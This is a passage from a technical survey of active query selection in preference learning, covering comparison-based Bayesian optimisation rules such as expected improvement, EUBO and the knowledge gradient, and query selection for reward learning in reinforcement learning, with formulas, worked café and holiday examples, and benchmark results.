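$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\, f(x)-\mu_{\max})\bigr] = (\mu(x)-\mu_{\max})\,\Phi(d) + s(x)\,\phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu_{\max}}{s(x)}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the utility at $x$, $\phi$ is the normal density, and $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest estimated utility among the items shown so far. This estimate replaces the best observed value, which is unavailable. A point scores well if its estimated utility is high, or uncertain enough that its true utility might be high.

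Five people used the tool to find a target image among 38 materials, with 50 trials for each method of choosing the second image. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which method was in use.

| How the tool chose the second image | Average clicks to find the target |
|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.56 |
| Most uncertain utility | 17.87 |
| Random, spread evenly over the settings | 18.40 |

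This is good evidence that chosen comparisons can halve a person's work, although the participants, unlike artists, had the target in front of them. Brochu and colleagues think that choosing the design with the most uncertain utility did badly because it favours extreme settings, which reveal little about the rest. In simulations with six settings, even expected improvement was far from the best design after 50 queries.

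Brochu and colleagues also found that Chu and Ghahramani's way of fitting the kernel, which picks the values that make the answers most probable, was unreliable with so few answers, so they set the kernel by rules of thumb.

### Unpredictable answers and informative ones

Uncertainty about a design's utility is a poor guide to how much a comparison will teach the learner, and so is uncertainty about the customer's answer. For example, if the learner already knows that two designs are equally good, the customer's choice between them is unpredictable but teaches the learner nothing.

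Information gain separates the two cases, but computing it directly requires the uncertainty about an entire function after each possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rewrote it in terms of the uncertainty about the answer, which has only two possible values. If $c$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy,

$$\mathrm{IG} = H(c) - \mathbb E_f\bigl[H(c \mid f)\bigr]$$

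The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the utility function. Suppose the learner predicts a 50–50 result for each of two duels. In one, the learner knows the designs are equally good, so both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. In the other, the first design wins either 95% or 5% of the time, and the learner does not know which. The second term is then 0.29 bits, and the gain is 0.71 bits.

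Houlsby and colleagues also turned preference learning into a classification problem, with each pair of designs as one item and the winner as its label. The classifier models the difference $g(x,x') = f(x)-f(x')$, whose kernel follows from the kernel $k$ for single designs:

$$k_g\bigl([x,x'],[y,y']\bigr) = k(x,y) + k(x',y') - k(x,y') - k(x',y)$$

Existing software for Gaussian process classification can therefore learn from comparisons.

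In *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, Fauvel and Chalk (2021) measured the same distinction with variances. They used the variance of the *probability* of winning. This variance is large only when the learner does not know how often a design would win. They derived a formula for it that is quick to compute and used it in a rule called the Maximally Uncertain Challenge. The rule compares the design that has the highest estimated utility with the challenger whose chance of beating it is most uncertain.

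### A model of the duel itself

González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, fitted a Gaussian process classifier to pairs of designs in order to predict who wins each duel. To rank single designs, they used the soft-Copeland score, a design's average chance of beating an opponent drawn evenly from the whole space $\mathcal X$:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal X)} \int_{\mathcal X} P(x \text{ beats } x')\, dx'$$

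Despite its name, this score is the Borda score for a continuous space. González and colleagues call the design with the highest score the Condorcet winner. The Borda and Condorcet winners are the same in their setting because a single utility function determines all the probabilities.

Their best method, duelling Thompson sampling, picks each pair in two steps:

1. It draws one random function from its current beliefs, computes every design's soft-Copeland score under that function, and picks the design with the highest score.
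2. It picks the opponent whose chance of winning against that design is most uncertain.

Early on, the random functions differ widely, so the first design varies a lot. As answers accumulate, the functions become more alike and the first design settles near the best one. The second step keeps the duel informative.

González and colleagues tested the method on four standard functions with one or two settings, using simulated answers and 200 duels per run. It did better than random duels, Brochu's expected improvement and two alternatives of their own. On one of the two-setting functions, they also ran Sparring, which treated each of roughly a thousand grid points as a separate arm. Sparring had to try every point before it improved, and took most of a 4,000-duel run to settle. The Gaussian process needed far fewer duels because each result also changed its estimates for similar designs.

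Modelling the duel means modelling pairs of designs, and a pair has twice as many settings as a single design, so the model has to cover a much larger space. In principle, a general model of pairs could represent circular preferences, which no utility function can, but all the tests used answers generated from a utility function.

### What each rule rewards

A pair can also be chosen for the better of its two members. Lin and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO, and Astudillo and colleagues extended it in 2023 to comparisons of more than two designs:

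$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb E\bigl[\max\{f(x_1), f(x_2)\}\bigr]$$

EUBO scores a pair by its value as a recommendation set. When answers contain no noise, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask, so EUBO picks the pair that most improves the next decision.

With noisy answers, that pair is the one with the highest knowledge gradient, the name in Bayesian optimisation for the expected value of information when the decision is which design to adopt. It depends on the expected utility of each design after each possible result. Researchers had considered that expectation impossible to compute exactly, because beliefs after a duel are not normal. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found a short formula for it. A win for $x_1$ means that $f(x_1)-f(x_2)+\varepsilon$ is positive, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. If current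 beliefs are normal, this sum and $f(x)$ are two correlated normal variables, and the mean of one when the other is positive is a textbook result:

$$\mathbb E[f(x)\mid x_1 \text{ wins}] = \mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),\, f(x_1)-f(x_2)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f(x_1)-f(x_2)]+1}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the expected difference $\mu(x_1)-\mu(x_2)$ divided by the same square root. The formula raises the estimate for designs that resemble the winner more than the loser, as it did for the coffee with 2 grams of syrup. It is exact for one step ahead, but the current beliefs it starts from are approximate.

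The café example shows how the rules differ. Suppose that after the first duel the owner keeps the 4-gram drink and must choose a challenger from the six amounts below. The figures treat the owner's beliefs at that point as normally distributed.

| Challenger | Estimated utility | Expected improvement | EUBO | Uncertainty about who wins (standard deviation) | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
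| 0 g | 0.21 | 0.34 | **0.70** | **0.30** | **0.22** |
| 2 g | 0.36 | **0.39** | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 4 g (the same drink) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 g | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 8 g | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 10 g | −0.36 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Expected improvement gives its second-highest score to a duel between the favourite drink and itself. It fixes the favourite's utility at 0.32 as the benchmark but leaves it uncertain as the challenger, so the drink appears to have a good chance of being better than itself. Bivariate expected improvement corrects this by comparing $f(x)$ with the favourite's uncertain utility. When one member of the pair is fixed, it ranks challengers in the same order as EUBO.

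The uncertainty rule scores 10 grams almost as high as 0 grams, even though 10 grams is probably the worst drink. The knowledge gradient for 10 grams is only about a fifth of that for 0 grams. 10 grams is unlikely to win its duel, and if it did, no drink would have an estimated utility above 0.10. After a duel between 4 grams and 0 grams, the winner's estimated utility is at least 0.56, whichever drink wins.

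### Benchmarks

Fauvel and Chalk compared nine rules on 34 test functions, with 80 simulated duels per run. On each function, a rule scored one point for every other rule it outranked, so the maximum total was 272.

| Rule | First design | Second design | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximally Uncertain Challenge | Highest estimated utility | Most uncertain chance of winning | 141 |
| Duelling upper confidence bound | Highest estimated utility | Highest optimistic utility | 141 |
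| Bivariate expected improvement | Best of those tried | Largest expected gain over the first | 111 |
| Duelling Thompson sampling (González) | Best in a random draw | Most uncertain chance of winning | 106 |
| Kernel Self-Sparring | Best in a random draw | Best in another random draw | 66 |
| Expected improvement | Best of those tried | Largest expected gain over a fixed estimate | 23 |
| Random | Random | Random | 21 |

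Expected improvement barely beat random choice, probably because it often compared a design with itself. It did halve the number of clicks in the study of 38 materials. One likely reason for the difference is that those materials were distinct, so the tool could not offer slight variations on the current best one. The scores may overstate how well the better rules would perform, because Fauvel and Chalk chose each function's kernel using 1,000 direct measurements of that function, which someone learning only from comparisons would not have.

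Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six functions with two to seven settings, giving each method just over 100 duels. They adjusted the noise so that 10% of answers were wrong when both designs were among the best 1%. The knowledge gradient found better designs than EUBO, random pairs and a modern form of expected improvement on five of the six functions. It remained competitive when the error rate was 30%. The modern expected improvement performed nearly as well, although it was not designed for comparisons.

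EUBO did better on a two-setting version of the Levy test function with perfectly consistent answers. After 50 queries, the utility of its recommended design was 0.0182 below the maximum, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. EUBO had placed both designs close to the estimated peak. The knowledge gradient's formula assumed noisy answers, which would make such close duels uninformative, so it placed its designs on either side of the peak instead. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the exact calculation helps only if the assumed noise is about right.

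### What the guarantees cover

These methods long had no regret bounds, and González and colleagues left the theory to later work. In 2023, Astudillo and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the gap in utility between the best design and the one EUBO recommends after $n$ queries shrinks faster than $1/n$. They also showed that a common version of expected improvement can fail to reach the best design however many questions it asks. With Bradley–Terry noise, the pair that EUBO picks is at most 0.28 units of utility worse than the best question, the same bound found for recommendation sets.

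In 2024, Xu and colleagues bounded the total regret during the search. Their algorithm keeps every utility function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and uses that set to choose designs optimistically. This extends Saha's approach from weighted sums of features to smooth functions. The bound depends on how much can be learned from duels about such a function, which grows quickly with the number of settings, so it guarantees little when a design has 20 settings and the user will answer only 50 questions.

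### Choosing along a line

With 20 settings and ten levels for each, there are $10^{40}$ possible pairs of designs, and one comparison reveals very little. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, asked people for more than a choice between two. In a projective query, the algorithm picks a starting design $x$ and a direction $\xi$, and the person moves a slider to the best point on the line:

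$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha} f(x + \alpha \xi)$$

Each answer shows that the person prefers the chosen point to every other point on the line. The line can vary one setting or several at once, though people find it harder to judge several changes together.

Mikkola and colleagues compared this with González's method on functions with 2, 6, 10 and 20 settings, allowing 100 queries for each. Every version with sliders beat every version with pairs, even when the algorithm chose the lines at random. Adjusting one setting at a time, in rotation, worked best on three of the functions. Expected improvement, which could pick diagonal lines, worked best with 20 settings. Counting queries favours the slider, because a person takes longer to find the best point on a line than to choose between two designs. The simulated users also had no trouble with lines that changed many settings, whereas real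 people would.

In a small test, participants placed a camphor molecule on a copper surface by adjusting its position and rotation one setting at a time, for 24 queries. A computer then refined each result to the nearest stable arrangement. Arrangements with lower energy were better.

| Who answered | Energy after refinement (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Two materials scientists | −1.01 to −1.03 |
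| A non-expert | −0.76 and −0.77 |
| Random answers | −0.64 to −0.96 |

The scientists already knew the best arrangement, so the test shows that the method can capture an expert's knowledge in 24 answers, but not that it can help an expert discover something new. The non-expert's answers did no better than random ones. The test had only ten runs in total.

A learner can also ask fewer questions by assuming more about the shape of the utility function. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) does this with hearing aids in mind, which specialists usually adjust from the wearer's description of what sounds wrong. It assumes that each wearer has one ideal combination of settings and that utility falls steadily with distance from it. The learner then estimates only two numbers per setting, the ideal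 value and how much the wearer minds deviations from it. This makes the search faster, but the model cannot represent a wearer who likes two quite different combinations and dislikes everything in between.

### Designs that crash

Some settings fail outright on a physical machine. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, point out that an ordinary comparison records a crash only as a loss to one other design, so the algorithm may keep trying similar settings. Their method, CrashPBO, lets the user report a crash, then adds artificial comparisons in which every successful design beats every crashed one. With ten successes, a single crash counts as ten losses, which sharply lowers the estimated utility of similar settings. The method works with any acquisition function, and Menn and colleagues used EUBO.

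In simulations where about half of all settings crashed, they also compared three ways of forming pairs:

| Pair | Crashes per experiment with EUBO | Crashes per experiment with CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|
| A new design and the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| A new design and the previous one | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Two new designs | 0.18 | 0.12 |

When each new design was compared with the best one so far, crash reports cut crashes by 63%. This pairing also led to slightly better final designs than the other two pairings. It needs only one new experiment per comparison, which matters when running an experiment takes longer than the user takes to answer. But the user has to remember the best result, look at a recording of it or run that experiment again.

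Three people then used CrashPBO to tune a small quadcopter's backflip, with 15 trials each. Starting from the same settings, one ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had only two or three crashes, but a trial with a crash typically took 75 seconds instead of 25. On a motorised pendulum that has to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with CrashPBO, compared with 8 for EUBO and 9 for random settings. With an added weight, the failures were 6, 8 and 12. Each pendulum figure comes from a single run, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulations.

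CrashPBO does not guarantee safety, because it learns about a dangerous region only by crashing there. Users can also report a crash when a design works but they strongly dislike it. This is convenient, but a hasty crash report does more harm than a mistaken comparison, because the algorithm then treats the design as having lost to every successful design.

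## How did query selection enter reinforcement learning?

Bayesian optimisation suits a controller with a few settings, because similar settings usually give similar results. But a reinforcement learning policy is often a neural network with hundreds or thousands of weights. A tiny change to one weight can decide whether a robot turns left or right at an obstacle, and so change everything it does afterwards. Comparing two sets of weights therefore gives little information about similar sets.

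A person also has to judge a policy indirectly, through its trajectories, and a good policy can produce a bad trajectory through bad luck or a difficult starting point. These trajectories must be generated before a selection rule can choose which pairs to show. If the two trajectories in each pair look almost the same, no selection rule can find a useful question to ask.

Finally, one answer covers many steps. The usual model adds up the rewards $r(s_t)$ of the states in a trajectory $\tau$ and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals:

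$$R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t), \qquad P(\tau_a \text{ beats } \tau_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_a)-R(\tau_b))}}$$

If a query compares two trajectories of 50 steps each, the learner has to infer 100 rewards from a single answer. Early methods simplified this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the edge of the lane. A trajectory's total reward is then the same weighted sum of its total features, so the learner has only a few weights to estimate, as in a duelling bandit with features.

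Preference elicitation was an obvious source of methods. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) had already restated inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, as a preference elicitation problem. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey of how robots can choose what to learn, lists the work of Chajewska, of Viappiani and Boutilier, and of Brochu alongside work on robots that question a teacher.

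### Choosing what to demonstrate

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *APRIL* (2012) with robot swarms in mind. An engineer may know what a swarm should achieve but be unable to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what each robot should do. The engineer can still watch two attempts by the swarm and say which was better.

The algorithm describes a policy both by its neural network's weights, which it uses to run the policy, and by a summary of behaviour, which it uses to learn what the expert likes. To build the summary, it groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time the robot spends in each. This requires no knowledge of the task. The utility of a trajectory with summary $u$ is the weighted sum $w^\top u$.

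An earlier version fitted a single set of weights $w$. Clusters that the expert had never seen got a weight of zero, so the algorithm needed a separate bonus for novelty to make the robot try anything new. APRIL instead considers every $w$ that agrees with the answers so far. It scores a new trajectory $u$ against the best one yet, $u^*$, by the expected utility of whichever the expert would select:

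$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\max(w^\top u,\; w^\top u^*)\bigr]$$

Akrour and colleagues took this criterion, the value of a recommendation set, from Viappiani and Boutilier. A trajectory scores well if its value under some plausible $w$ is far above that of the current best, even if its value is low under others.

Averaging over all possible $w$ takes too much computation, so APRIL fits only two. It fits one as if the expert will prefer the new trajectory and the other as if the expert will not. A $w$ that fits the earlier answers comfortably counts more in the score. The algorithm averages this score over several simulated runs of each candidate policy and demonstrates the policy with the highest average. The guarantees that Viappiani and Boutilier proved for the exact value do not apply to this approximation.

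Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems with a simulated expert. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the other, a doctor sets a cancer drug's dose each month for a year, trading off the size of the tumour against the toxicity of the treatment. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with an expert's demonstration.

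| Task | Weights in the policy | Rounds needed by inverse reinforcement learning | Comparisons APRIL needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 37 | 7 | 15 |
| Cancer treatment | 397 | 2 | 15 |

Fifteen one-bit answers could replace an expert demonstration. It is unclear how much the selection rule contributed, because neither task included a comparison with random queries. Akrour and colleagues compared the rule with random choice only in an artificial problem, where the learner searched 1,000 fixed points for the one with the highest utility. The rule did better, but its advantage shrank as they raised the number of dimensions from 10 to 100.

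### Pairs on which plausible policies differ

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked experts to compare pairs of short clips instead of whole attempts. Both clips start from the same state and, in most tasks, last 10 or 20 steps. The method has no reward function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip that looks more like what that policy would have done. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after every answer.

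They tried two ways of choosing a pair. Query by disagreement picks a starting state, draws two policies from the current beliefs, and simulates both from that state. If the resulting clips differ by more than a set threshold, it shows them to the expert; otherwise it tries another state. The threshold is high enough to make the pairs easy to tell apart. If one clip were exactly what the expert wanted, the model would give the expert a 95% chance of choosing it.

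Expected belief change generates many candidate pairs in the same way and picks the one whose answer should alter the beliefs most. If $P(\theta)$ is the current probability of policy $\theta$ and $P_y(\theta)$ is its probability after answer $y$, the score is

$$\sum_{y} P(y) \int \bigl|P(\theta) - P_y(\theta)\bigr|\, d\theta$$

It did slightly better than query by disagreement on three of the four tasks but took about ten times as long to compute.

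The benefit of choosing queries instead of asking random ones depended heavily on the task. On the mountain car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones, and choosing queries also helped greatly in balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart and later pairs repeated earlier ones. On the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, only 25 random queries were enough to find the target policy, which left little room for improvement. Choosing queries also made little difference in balancing a bicycle, where all clips started with the bicycle nearly upright and good policies were common and easy to distinguish from bad ones.

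The tenfold saving overstates the value of selection alone. The random method drew its policies from the prior, ignoring the expert's earlier answers, while both active methods drew theirs from the updated beliefs. Some of the gain may therefore come from generating better pairs rather than choosing among them. The simulated expert also answered exactly as the learner's model assumed.

### Building the question from scratch

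In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built a system that learned how people want a car to drive. It generated each pair of drives as part of selecting the question, rather than picking from existing clips. It searched the continuous space of steering and acceleration for the two drives that would make the best question, subject to the car's physics and the presence of other vehicles.

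The best question is the one that removes the most volume from the set of possible rewards. The learner starts by giving every set of feature weights $w$ a share of the total volume. An answer $y$ multiplies each share by a factor $f_y(w)$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if $w$ explains the answer well. Since the learner does not know which answer it will get, it maximises the smaller of the two expected losses:

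$$\max_{\tau_a,\,\tau_b}\; \min\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[1-f_a(w)\bigr],\; \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[1-f_b(w)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

If answers are always accurate, Sadigh and colleagues' method picks the question that comes closest to halving the possibilities, much like polyhedral conjoint analysis. They proved a bound on how many rounds it needs to converge. In simulated driving, it approached the true reward faster than a method that did not choose its queries and one that did not synthesise them. They then tested it with real people.

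Volume removal became a popular rule in robotics, but it can fail when answers are noisy. If $f_y(w)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, a pair of identical drives gets the highest possible score. Every $w$ gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the total volume but leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged. Information gain gives such a pair a score of zero, so *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) used it instead, and also considered how easily a person could answer.

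The scene limits what even a perfect search over drives can reveal about a person's preferences. If no pedestrian crosses the road, comparing drives can't reveal how much room the person wants the car to leave for pedestrians. *CRED* (2026) extends the search to the environment. An outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation to choose features of the environment, and an inner loop searches for the most informative pair of trajectories in that environment.

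### Asking only what separates good policies

Volume removal and expected belief change treat all uncertainty about the reward or policy as equally worth removing. The robot that gathers food showed why this can be wasteful, since only some of the rewards affected its choice of route. Lindner and colleagues turned that observation into a selection rule, information-directed reward learning, which works as follows:

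1. It draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and trains a policy for each. These are the policies that could plausibly be optimal.
2. It finds the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. Writing $G(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, it chooses

$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\,\pi'} \mathrm{Var}\bigl[G(\pi) - G(\pi')\bigr]$$

3. It asks the query whose answer has the highest information gain about $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$.

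In the food example, the cherry and the pear do not affect this difference, so only questions about the apple and the corn have any information gain.

The query can be a comparison of short clips, a rating of a single state or any other question whose answer depends on the reward, so it doesn't have to show the two policies themselves. In tests ranging from small grid worlds to simulated robots, the method needed fewer queries than methods that aimed to learn the whole reward, and the policies it found were as good or better. The main drawback is the computation required, because the learner has to train policies for several possible rewards to decide what to ask.

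The travel agent's problem shows how the rules differ. The agent was choosing a holiday for a customer with one of three utility functions, and only the beach or the city could be the best booking. If each holiday is a trajectory and answers are accurate, the scores are:

| Rule | Quantity scored | Cruise or camping? | Beach or city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRIL | Expected utility of the option selected | 2.6 | **9.6** |
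| Expected belief change | Total expected change in the probabilities | **0.96** | 0.64 |
| Volume removal | Share of possibilities removed by the less helpful answer | **40%** | 20% |
| Information-directed reward learning | Bits learned about the difference between beach and city | 0.17 | **0.72** |

APRIL and information-directed reward learning choose the question about the beach and the city, which is the only one that can improve the booking. The other two rules choose the question that reveals more about the customer but does not change the booking.

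Learning more than the current decision requires is useful if the robot will later face other tasks. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the designer decide how much to learn by specifying how to measure the closeness of the learned reward to the true one. The learner then selects queries that bring the two close under that measure.

### Disagreement among neural networks

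These methods need a probability distribution over rewards or policies. That is practical for a few feature weights, but exact Bayesian updating is far too slow for a neural network. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted reward models that could work from raw observations, including the screen images of Atari games, so they used a faster substitute, training several reward networks on the same answers with some randomness in each network's training. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for clips like those in the training data and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

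"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) chose queries by sampling many pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from the agent's recent behaviour. Each network in an ensemble of reward models predicted which clip in a pair a person would prefer, and people compared the pairs for which the predictions had the highest variance. The agent kept training on the learned reward while the answers came in. It learned simulated robot tasks from about 700 human comparisons and Atari games from about 5,500.

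The experiment showed that preference learning could work with deep networks, but selecting queries by disagreement did not reliably help. Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method and leaves the rest unchanged. When they chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement, performance on some tasks improved. They described disagreement as a crude approximation and wrote that queries should ideally maximise the expected value of information, citing APRIL, but they left that to future work.

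It helps explain the result that a handful of networks gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and that the pairs with the most disagreement may be strange clips that have little to do with good behaviour. The random baseline was also much stronger than Wilson's because its clips came from an agent that had already learned from earlier answers, so even random pairs showed increasingly relevant behaviour. In the holiday example, selecting the pair with the most disagreement would again give the cruise and camping, because the variance of the predicted answer across the three utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.24 for that pair and 0.16 for the beach and the city.

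Later tests of query selection were more favourable, at least on harder tasks. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) first let the agent explore without any reward, so that even the earliest clips showed varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changed, they relabelled all the agent's past experience with the new rewards. They compared random queries with queries chosen by disagreement or by entropy, which picks the pairs whose winner the model predicts least confidently. Both rules beat random choice in training a four-legged robot to walk. Neither beat it on simpler tasks, such as two-legged walking. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had found the same in Atari games in 2018.

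Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) followed this with *B-Pref*, a benchmark of walking and object-handling tasks with simulated teachers, some of which make mistakes, skip questions or pay more attention to the end of a clip. Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy again did better than choosing them at random, but rules that spread the queries evenly over the possible behaviours did not, and took longer to run.

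The two rules that did best measure only how uncertain the predicted answer is. They do not measure the value of the decision, which APRIL does, or how well a pair separates good policies. They had an advantage on harder tasks, which shows that even a rough measure can help when useful pairs are rare. However, a simulated teacher that answers from the task's true reward is much more consistent than a person.

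### Keeping the uncertainty in a few dimensions

Training several networks multiplies the computation required, and each must be retrained on all the data after new answers arrive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes PreferenceEKF, which tracks the uncertainty of a single network in a small number of dimensions.

A reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights. A normal distribution over all of them would need a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. But training usually moves the weights along far fewer directions than there are weights. The method finds these directions by training the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and recording its weights along the way. Standard matrix methods then extract the 200 main directions of movement. The full set of weights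 $\theta$ becomes a function of just 200 numbers $z$:

$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta_*$ is the network at the end of the brief training, and the columns of $A$ are the 200 directions. The covariance matrix now has 40,000 entries.

An extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the beliefs about $z$. After each answer, it compares the result $y$ with the predicted probability $\hat y$ and moves the mean $\mu$ in proportion to the surprise:

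$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat y)$$

The factor $K$ is large in directions where the network is uncertain and the answer is informative, and close to zero when the model predicts the answer with near certainty. Each update uses only the latest answer, without retraining on old ones. To choose the next query, the learner samples 100 networks from its current distribution over networks and uses them to estimate the information gain of every available pair.

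Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each learner was allowed 60 queries from a fixed pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step clips. The labels came from the true rewards, with an error rate of roughly 5% to 15%. PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes, a fifth of the time an ensemble of five networks needed.

They also compared each model with a version of itself that chose queries at random. The score is how well the model predicted preferences on test pairs, averaged over the course of learning. The $p$-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a benefit from query selection if it actually had no benefit.

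| How the model represents uncertainty | Benefit of chosen over random queries | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Normal approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

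The ensemble gained the most from query selection, but PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher when both used it. Selection added only about 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so even with random queries it would have beaten the ensemble with selected ones. In these tests, the method of learning from each answer affected the score more than the choice of queries.

PreferenceEKF's chosen queries also lost their advantage over random ones when Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy. Both rules worked well in *B-Pref*, but its agent kept generating new clips as it learned, while Zhou and Biyik used a fixed pool.

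Better predictions of preferences did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards that each method had learned with chosen queries. These policies performed about equally well, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Sixty answers were apparently enough for every method to learn a usable reward on these tasks, so a more accurate reward model could do little to improve the policy.

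### When every query is a physical trial

Queries take the most time and effort when a person has to experience each option. Someone trying a powered exoskeleton has to walk in it for a while before judging a new setting. The designer also can't predict how the setting will affect that person's effort or speed, so a comparison that looks informative in theory may be impossible to arrange.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, learn two models at once. A forward model predicts the outcomes a setting will produce for a user, and a reward model estimates how much the user values those outcomes. In each trial, the user compares a new setting with the previous one. The system measures the outcomes and records the user's preference, so each trial improves both models.

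They compared three ways of choosing the next setting. The first picks it at random. The second uses mutual information, another name for information gain, and picks the setting whose predicted outcomes would make the most informative comparison. The third, Boundary Lookahead, judges a trial by its effect on other comparisons. It collects 32 settings, the set $Z$, for which the model is unsure whether the user would prefer them to the current one and could become surer through more trials. It then picks the setting $x$ that should resolve the most uncertainty across that set:

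$$\text{score}(x) = U(Z) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(Z) \text{ after trying } x\bigr]$$

Here $U(Z)$ is the average information still to be gained from comparing the current setting with those in $Z$. The expectation accounts for either answer and for the improvement in both models. A trial can therefore score well by clarifying what the user wants or by making later questions easier to arrange.

All 30 users were simulated. With eight kinds of outcome, the number of queries needed to predict preferences with 10% error was:

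| Selection rule | Queries | Time at two minutes per query |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Fourteen hours is still too long for most users, but the figure includes many comparisons between nearly equal outcomes. For pairs that differed by at least 8% of the reward scale, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries, which would take under two hours.

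Mutual information lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random choice. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage throughout. Park and Collins attribute mutual information's decline to regions with little data, where versions of the reward model extrapolate differently. A comparison there looks informative because the versions disagree, but the answer does little to improve predictions elsewhere. Brochu and colleagues had seen a similar problem, finding that their most uncertain designs were extreme ones.

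Noise slowed every method, but it increased the percentage of queries that active selection saved. People are most likely to make mistakes on uncertain comparisons, but mutual information, unlike plain uncertainty about the answer, is low for questions whose answers would be mostly noise. Selecting queries by mutual information, or by Boundary Lookahead, which uses the same calculation, therefore tends to avoid these questions, while random selection does not.

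The simulation made that calculation easier than it would be in practice. When scoring queries, the learner used the same level of reward noise that the simulator used to generate the answers. The noise also mainly affected close comparisons. A simulated user reversed a preference 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 2% of the scale, but only 0.2% of the time when they differed by 8%. A real user who gets tired or misunderstands a question might also reverse a strong preference, and the rate of such errors would not be known in advance.

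The better active rule also depends on how the learned reward will be used. After 1,000 queries, the settings chosen with mutual information and Boundary Lookahead were about equally good when all settings remained available. Park and Collins then restricted four of the eight controls in 210 different ways, as a new device or a safety rule might, and had the system choose again without further queries. Boundary Lookahead's choices were closest to the best available. Its queries had covered more of the user's preferences, including some that had not affected the original choice.

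## What can be proved about preference queries in reinforcement learning?

Most of the query rules for robots and games came without a proof that they would lead to a good policy. Duelling bandit proofs can fill that gap if the learner treats a whole policy as an arm. Suppose a person values a trajectory $\tau$ by a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$. A policy $\pi$ produces different trajectories on different runs, so its features are an average,

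$$\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)]$$

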